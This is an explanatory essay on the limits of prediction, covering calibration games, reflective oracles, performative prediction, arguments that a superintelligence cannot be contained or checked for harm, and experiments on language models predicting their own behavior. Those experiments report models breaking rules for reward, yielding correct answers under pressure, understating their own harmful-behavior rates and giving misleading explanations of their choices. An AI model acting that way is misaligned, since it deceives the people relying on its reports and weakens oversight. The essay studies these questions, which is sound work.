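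Hart's own proof is short. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance, she could work out the probability of rain each day, round it to one of a fixed set of forecasts, and announce it. Over many days, her record would be good. So she has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games between two players who each have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. In such a game, if the forecaster can keep the expected error within some limit by replying to each rainmaker's strategy separately, then a single random strategy keeps it within that limit against every rainmaker, which is not true of games in general. The proof shows that *N*³ days are enough to reduce the expected error to 1/*N*. Reducing the error to ten percentage points takes at most 1,000 days, and reducing it to one point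 takes at most a million days, or about 2,700 years.

### How the random forecasts work

The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists without saying what it is. Foster and Hart describe one that requires only simple bookkeeping. For each possible forecast, the forecaster keeps count of how many more rainy days there have been than the forecast implied. Suppose she uses only multiples of 10% and has this record:

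| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days expected | Rainy days observed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Suppose a forecaster has had 3 more wet days than her forecasts implied when she said 40%, and 1 more dry day than they implied when she said 50%. For the next day, she chooses between these two forecasts at random, saying 40% with probability ¼ and 50% with probability ¾. These odds balance the two excesses, because ¼ × 3 = ¾ × 1.

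Rain worsens the record for 40% if she said 40% and improves the record for 50% if she said 50%. Dry weather does the reverse. The odds she chose make these effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the rainmaker does. A remainder is left because the two forecasts are ten points apart, and a finer grid of forecasts makes it smaller. If some forecast has no excess, she uses that one.

### What the opponent must not see

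The proof requires the rainmaker to decide before he sees the random draw. If he hears "40%" first, he can make it rain, and if he hears "50%", he can keep it dry. Randomising therefore helps only against a counterpredictive device that has to calculate the forecast for itself instead of receiving the announcement, because such a device can calculate only the odds of each forecast.

Forecasters can manage without secrecy in two ways, both of which relax the test. Foster and Hart propose continuous calibration, which treats forecasts of 69.9% and 70% as nearly the same. A deterministic forecaster can always pass this test, even if the rainmaker hears each forecast before he decides. If he makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, she can keep her forecasts close to 50%, some just below and some just above. It rains after the lower forecasts and stays dry after the higher ones, but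 the test counts them together, and it rains after about half of them.

The other way is to let the forecaster name two nearby probabilities and judge her by the better one. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) shows that a deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated under this rule.

### How little calibration guarantees

A forecaster who follows the bookkeeping method never looks at the sky. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it repairs the past record rather than predicting anything. Her forecasts can be calibrated without being useful, like those of the forecaster who announces 30% every morning.

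The Brier score distinguishes between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always right scores 0.

Calibration still helps people who act on someone else's forecasts. A traveller who wants an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 70% can apply this rule in any city with calibrated forecasts, without first studying the local forecaster's habits. But a calibrated record is weak evidence of skill. The American website FiveThirtyEight found that events it had given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time, over 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart think such records should not surprise us, because calibration is so easy to achieve.

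### Programs that predict each other

In Matching Pennies, unlike the rain game, both players make predictions. Each chooses heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because whichever player is losing would have chosen differently. Like Scriven's chooser and predictor, they cannot both learn the other's choice by simulating each other.

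*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an imaginary device that would let such programs reason about each other. In computer science, an oracle is a device that a program can consult for answers it could not calculate itself. An oracle that solved the halting problem would not be enough, because it could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult the same oracle.

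A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A question consists of a program *M*, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability *p*. The oracle has to follow three rules:

- If *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the answer is yes.
- If *M* outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

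A program can ask the oracle, "Do I output 1 with probability greater than ½?" and do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle answers yes.

| Probability *q* of the answer yes | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than ½ | More than ½ | Always yes | No |
| Exactly ½ | Exactly ½ | Either | Yes |
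| More than ½ | Less than ½ | Always no | No |

The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, and the program outputs 1 half the time. The program still does the opposite of every answer it receives, but the question was about the program's odds, which are exactly ½. With randomising, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*, so its reaction is continuous instead of jumping, and a continuous reaction has a fixed point. Fallenstein and colleagues use a more general fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can follow the rules for all programs at once.

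A program with two actions can use the oracle to choose between them. It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability greater than ½ exactly when the first action has the higher expected payoff, and asks the oracle about that program. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs that choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each program plays heads half the time. This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem that two devices cannot infer each other, because each program knows the other's odds but not its next choice.

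### Whether anyone could build a reflective oracle

No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. Suppose a program O could. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program D can contain its own text. D can therefore go through O's possible coin tosses and calculate, to within 0.1, the probability *q* that O would answer yes to "Does D output 1 with probability greater than ½?" D then outputs 0 if its estimate is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

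If D outputs 0, *q* is more than 0.4. But D is then certain to output 0, so O should never answer yes, and *q* should be 0. If D outputs 1, *q* is at most 0.6, but O should always answer yes, and *q* should be 1. O breaks the rules in both cases. The imaginary oracle avoids this because no program can calculate its odds of answering yes. A program can estimate the odds by asking the same question many times, but any fixed number of answers leaves some uncertainty, which is enough to keep the program's reaction continuous with the odds.

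*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's odds so that they converge on the correct values, although nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any given time. Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

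The same paper applies reflective oracles to a problem about learning that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Players who learn about each other from experience need to start with beliefs that give some probability to what the others will actually do, which is difficult to arrange when the others are also learning. The 2025 paper constructs a set of strategies that meets this requirement, and the players then come close to a Nash equilibrium over time. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players consult the same oracle.

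Reflective oracles therefore show that perfect mutual prediction of odds is consistent, not that any predictor inside the universe could achieve it.

### Retraining a model on data it has changed

Forecasters usually don't know the reaction curve. They publish a forecast, see what happens and adjust, which is also how companies keep machine-learning models up to date. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced a theory of this process, which they called performative prediction.

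In their theory, each model θ leads people to behave in a certain way once it is in use, and so produces its own data, *D*(θ). There are two ways for a model to be the best:

- A model is **stable** if no other model would fit the data it produces better.
- A model is **optimal** if it fits its own data better than any other model would fit the data that the other model would produce.

Retraining means repeatedly replacing the current model with the one that best fits the data it has produced. A stable model is a fixed point of this process, since retraining leaves it unchanged. The theorem of 2020, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove in their survey, gives a condition under which retraining always reaches a stable model. It uses three quantities:

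- ε measures how much the data change when the model changes.
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit.
- β measures how much a change in the data changes the slope of the error.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ. In the election example, the model is a single number, *p*. If we measure its error by the squared difference from the result, γ and β are both 2, so retraining is sure to converge if ε is less than 1. The forecast with a reaction of 0.2 therefore converges, while the one with 1.2 does not.

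If the condition or the assumptions behind it fail, there is no guarantee. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, even when they hold, retraining needs infinitely many rounds to reach the stable model exactly. In practice, people stop when the updates become small enough.

The condition often fails when someone acts on a threshold. For example, school counsellors may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some value, so a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case in which, because of a jump like this, an optimal model exists but no stable one does.

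Randomising solves the problem, as it does in the rain game. A company can choose among several models at random, and this mixture can be stable on average when no single model is. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses the minimax theorem to prove directly that such mixtures exist. Earlier work had shown that common training methods find them, but only after deploying many models, and each deployment tries out a model on real people.

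The theory also applies to language models trained on text written by earlier models. Repeated training of this kind can make a model lose some of the variety in the original text, which researchers call model collapse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects language model retraining to the earlier results on stability.

### Why a stable forecast can be a bad one

Perdomo (2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*) proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when a small change in a forecast causes a sudden change in how people react. The result allows forecasts to affect the outcomes but not the other data about the people concerned. The forecaster first makes forecasts for real cases, using a calibration method that adjusts her forecasting rule after each outcome. For every new case, she then picks one of those rules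 at random. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases in the first stage, so four times as many cases halve it.

Perdomo also showed that such forecasts can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose that an event's probability depends on the published forecast. It is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if the forecast is more than 50%. No single forecast can match the probability, but the forecaster can choose at random between 50% and 50.01%. The event then happens about half the time, so her forecasts pass a test that treats the two values as the same.

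| Forecasts | How often the event happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50.01%, at random | About 50% | 0.25 |
| Always 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Always 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The calibrated forecaster does no better than someone guessing a coin toss. Always saying 0% or always saying 100% is slightly miscalibrated but 25 times more accurate. She can't discover this from her own data, because she has only seen what happens when she publishes about 50%. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber.

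A forecaster can reduce her errors by learning what people will do or by steering them towards something easier to predict, and judging her by accuracy rewards both. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies payments that reward a forecaster most for being honest when she has no influence on the event. It shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, if her forecasts do influence the event, the forecast that earns her the most is almost never one that comes true.

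For example, suppose that lenders and suppliers read a forecast of whether a shop will survive the year, and that publishing *p* makes its chance of survival 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The stable forecast is 40%, which retraining would find, and its average squared error is 0.24. Publishing 0% has an average squared error of 0.20, so a forecaster paid for accuracy would earn the most by publishing 0%, which would lower the shop's chance of survival from 40% to 20%. If the chance were 0.3 + 0.5*p* instead, the forecaster would earn the most by publishing 100%, which would raise the shop's chance from 60% to 80%.

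## Whether the theorems limit a superintelligence

A forecaster can choose which forecast to make true only if it knows in advance how people will react. A superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, might know this better than anyone. Several writers have used the limits on embedded predictors to argue about how much such a system could foresee, or how well people could foresee its actions.

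### The gremlin and the scientist

In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (January 2026), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence calls the demon a straw man. Laplace introduced it to explain why people, who lack its knowledge, need probability. Lawrence calls this ignorance "Laplace's gremlin".

The demon needs laws, data and computation. Lawrence takes Wolfram's idea that some computations are irreducible, meaning they have no shortcut, and extends it to the laws and the data. He asks whether a proof that any of the three is irreducible would give an impossibility theorem for "demon-like intelligences", and answers "I don't know".

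The answer depends on what "demon-like" means. If it means predicting everything exactly, no new theorem is needed to rule it out. In a universe like ours, some of the data arrive too late to use, and by Lloyd's estimates no computer inside the universe could perform enough steps to simulate all of it. If it means predicting most of what people want to know, computational irreducibility doesn't rule it out, because a system can be irreducible in detail but easy to forecast in outline, as Rule 30 appears to be. Irreducible laws would be a much bigger problem, because no rule would be shorter than the full record of events, and science would fail along with the demon. Correct eclipse forecasts are evidence that our world is not like that.

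Vastola also replaces Laplace's demon with one that has to obey physics and therefore works like a scientist. It measures what it can reach, builds approximate models, runs simulations and experiments, and adjusts its beliefs. A person may ask it anything and set the accuracy required, but it must answer within her lifetime. Vastola expects this demon to answer every question that people will ever be able to answer. His demon can't predict everything exactly, but it is still far more capable than any person.

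He is less convincing about human behavior. He gives three reasons why even the new demon could not predict exactly what someone will do next. Small disturbances can change people's actions, nobody can repeat the situation that matters, and the calculation might take longer than the person's life. He infers that human behavior "may as well also be considered random", and that an AI the demon cannot see through may as well have free will.

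Behavior can be impossible to predict exactly and still be far from random. If a commuter takes the 8:05 train on 95 days out of 100, a forecaster who always predicts the 8:05 is right 95% of the time. The argument also applies less well to an AI than to a person, because anyone who has the AI's program can repeat the situation. A copy given the same input and random numbers makes the same choice if its hardware does the arithmetic the same way.

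### Predicting something smarter than oneself

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asks instead whether people could predict a superintelligence. He argues that they could not consistently predict its specific actions, even if they knew its goals. If they could, they would be able to make the same decisions themselves and would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter.

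This is a good argument about a person who predicts by working out the best action herself, but there are other ways to predict. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program overnight can learn its next move without being able to find that move herself. A person can also predict a result without predicting the steps leading to it. An amateur who plays a strong chess program does not know which moves it will make, but she knows that she will lose.

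Yampolskiy's argument also limits only the weaker side. Nothing in it prevents the superintelligence from predicting people.

### No program can check every program for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, use the halting theorem to argue that nobody could reliably keep a superintelligence from doing harm. Suppose that a program called Harm could read any program and its input, and always decide correctly whether running it would harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that does two things:

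- It runs T on I, in isolation, so that this step harms nobody.
- If T stops, it carries out a fixed harmful act.

The new program harms people exactly when T stops on I. We could therefore find out whether T stops on I by applying Harm to the new program, and we could do this for every program and input. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it has little to do with harm. The same argument shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever play a tune. Rice's theorem gives the same result for nearly all such questions, and Alfonseca and colleagues also use it to suggest that people might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. But people don't need a method that works for every possible machine to judge a particular one.

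Yampolskiy himself notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. For one program and one input, the question has a single answer, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding it.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply, in effect, that a superintelligence could run any program, so checking it would be as hard as checking every program. They are right that the problem can return for a single machine if we ask about all its possible inputs, since one of those inputs could be T. But this requires a machine that is allowed to run T for as long as T takes and then act on the result. If the machine has to stop after a fixed number of steps, anyone can find out what it does with a given input by running an isolated copy for that many steps.

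A language model has such a limit if its operator caps the length of its answers. The question is then decidable, but there are too many possible inputs for any computer to test them all. If a model reads prompts of 100 tokens (short pieces of text) from a vocabulary of 50,000, it can receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard the problem is with busy beavers, the programs that write the most symbols before they stop, among all programs of a given size that start with an empty memory. When they wrote their paper, nobody knew whether about 40 of the programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all of these cases and proved that the five-state record of 47,176,870 steps is the longest possible run before stopping. The halting theorem never ruled this out, because there are only finitely many five-state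 programs. Six-state programs are much harder, and by 2016 the record for them was already more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

### Programs written to be checked

Programmers can also write programs in ways that make a proof possible. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers have used this approach, called formal verification, for train scheduling. They dismiss it for superintelligence because it works only for restricted kinds of programs, and a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

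Writing a program in a general language does not rule out proving things about it. In 2009, an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The team had written seL4 in C, a general language, and designed it with the proof in mind.

A checker can also avoid the theorem by not answering every question. Suppose it returns "proved safe", "found harmful" or "don't know", and its users run only programs it has proved safe. Such a checker can work without ever making a mistake, and it can return "don't know" for the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. The drawback is that its users must reject some harmless programs.

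In Alfonseca and colleagues' model, harm comes from one explicit instruction, so a monitor could run the program and stop it just before that instruction, without predicting anything. The model leaves out the real difficulty, that harmful actions are not labeled. An email can be harmless or disastrous depending on who reads it, and judging it requires knowledge of people.

Large language models are also much harder to verify than seL4, because their behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from instructions that people wrote. This obstacle is serious, but it results from how people now build AI systems and does not follow from the halting theorem.

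### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

None of these results settles how well a real AI can predict its own behavior, which researchers have measured in language models. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than other models can. The researchers asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second letter of their answer would be if asked to complete a certain sentence. They then gave the model that sentence to complete and checked the prediction. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

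Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained one model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and another on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. They tested both on kinds of prompts that neither had seen in training.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
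|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't just come from one model being more capable. More training data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it to imitate 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of questions about itself. Its predictions of its own behavior then matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, so the predictions had partly shifted with the change.

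Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself. To predict the second letter of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount", it might first work out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then find the "u". This would explain why the models failed with longer answers, such as predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive. A language model runs its whole network once for each token, so to simulate a long answer before predicting, it would have to fit the work of hundreds of runs into one.

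The self-predictions could succeed because they were about a separate run, which never received the prediction. The models had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Later experiments

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that one model may predict itself better than another does only because the two differ in training data or design. It tests models without extra training, for example by asking them whether a sentence is grammatical. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

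*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether a model can tell how much randomness it was using when it wrote a text. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own texts than on those of other models.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a change to a question would change their answer. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a school maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had said it would make no difference. Training improved this ability in three families of models, but models were not consistently better than other models at predicting themselves. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although in another pair, each model predicted itself better than the other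 did.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied broader tendencies, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure or breaks the rules to get a reward. They compared 12 models' predictions with their measured behavior in nine evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
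| The model itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

These models' answers reflected some information about how AI systems behave but very little about each model's own peculiarities, and the most capable models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones. On questions about harmful behavior, the models also gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

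Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of their own behavior. This improved some of the models' predictions, but the training also changed their behavior, so the models partly described their earlier behavior. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because an accurate self-description has to remain true after the training that produced it.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives some reasons to expect language models to have poor self-knowledge. People learn how they behave by watching themselves for years, but a language model doesn't remember its earlier conversations, and its training gives it little incentive to predict itself.

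However, some evidence suggests that models' explanations of their decisions help predict what they will decide in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then had to predict what each model would decide in a slightly different case. The predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they read the explanations. Explanations by other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger.

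But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and swerving into four women. It chose to let the car go straight. The reason it gave was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Researchers also disagree about what to call the advantage that Binder and colleagues found. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, but doesn't take this to show that they are aware of their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly argue that a model could get these results by running its ordinary calculation on the hypothetical question, without any separate ability to observe itself.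 This disagreement doesn't matter for prediction, as long as the answers are correct.

Together, the experiments suggest that training can give a model an advantage in predicting its own short answers, but models are poor at predicting their own general tendencies. The theorems don't explain these failures, because they guarantee failure only on questions like "Will your answer to this question be no?", which every model gets wrong, however well it predicts its other answers.

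### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI systems have also come close to the best human forecasters on questions about elections, prices and other world events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from its ForecastBench benchmark. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026. ForecastBench includes no questions built to defeat a particular forecaster, so a model's score, whether better or worse than the humans', is not evidence about the theorems' limits.

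### Five tasks for a superintelligence

How much the theorems limit a superintelligence depends on what it has to predict.

| Task | Result whose assumptions hold | What it rules out | How much accuracy remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid's orbit | The light-cone limit | Certainty that nothing unseen will interfere | Nearly all of it. Errors can be a few kilometres over eight years |
| The choice of a person who is told the forecast | The argument about counterpredictive devices, if she does the opposite | A correct yes/no forecast announced to her | None for her, but up to 100% for people who don't defy forecasts |
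| The choice of a person who is not told | Breuer's theorem and the light-cone limit | Complete knowledge of the world she is part of, and certainty | No fixed ceiling. It depends on the data and on how much chance affects her |
| A rival AI of equal ability | Wolpert's second theorem, if each AI's question leaves the other's open | Both AIs always being right about each other | One can always be right, or both can be right 75% of the time in the coin-toss case |
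| The AI's own next decision | Wolpert's first theorem | A correct answer to "Will your answer be no?" | Up to 100% for decisions that don't go against the forecast, but often with no time gained |

The asteroid Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface in April 2029. Radar measurements in 2021 reduced the uncertainty about its position during the pass from hundreds of kilometres to a few. An unseen object could still hit it first, but this is extremely unlikely. A superintelligence would gain little by thinking harder, because the remaining error comes mostly from the measurements. The Earth's gravity will magnify that error during the pass, so forecasts for later decades will need new measurements after it.

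People might also respond to a forecast of an impact by preventing it, which would make the forecast false, as Scriven suggested for comets. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small moon of an asteroid and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour.

Suppose an AI advises 1,000 people, knows exactly how each of them reacts to forecasts, and has to tell each of them which of two products they will buy. If 50 of them always do the opposite of what they hear, the AI will be wrong about those 50, though it can be right about the other 950. It could still predict the 50 correctly if it kept their forecasts in sealed envelopes until they had bought.

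The AI's accuracy would also overstate its foresight, because some people do whatever the forecast says.

A person who is not told a superintelligence's forecast could not work it out as Scriven's chooser does, because the calculation would be much larger than any she could carry out.

A simpler way for her to defeat the forecast is to base her choice between tea and coffee on the decay of a radioactive atom, with even odds for each. If quantum chance is real, no predictor can then be right more than half the time on average. People rarely choose like this, so the practical limit is how much the AI knows about them.

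Wolpert's theorem applies to a superintelligence and a rival AI of equal ability whatever methods they use. But it has little effect if each nearly always faces the same question, because both can then be right nearly all the time.

Looking inside the rival may not help much. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could predict, from transcripts of two weaker models, whether a given change to the prompt would change their behavior. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. Giving Claude three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. Running the weaker model on the changed prompt gives the answer directly, so a copy of the rival would be much more useful than tools for looking inside it.

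A rival that wants to be unpredictable can choose at random, as in Matching Pennies. If it wants to cooperate, it may instead try to be predictable, for example by publishing a simple rule and following it.

An AI can learn its next decision early by running a copy of itself on a faster machine, since a copy on the same hardware would finish no sooner. The prediction holds as long as the AI does not change its mind when it learns the answer.

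An AI can also decide now what it will do later. If it predicts that it will accept an offer tomorrow, and nothing gives it a reason to refuse before then, it can make the prediction true by accepting. For simple choices like this, its accuracy depends on how consistently it follows its plans.
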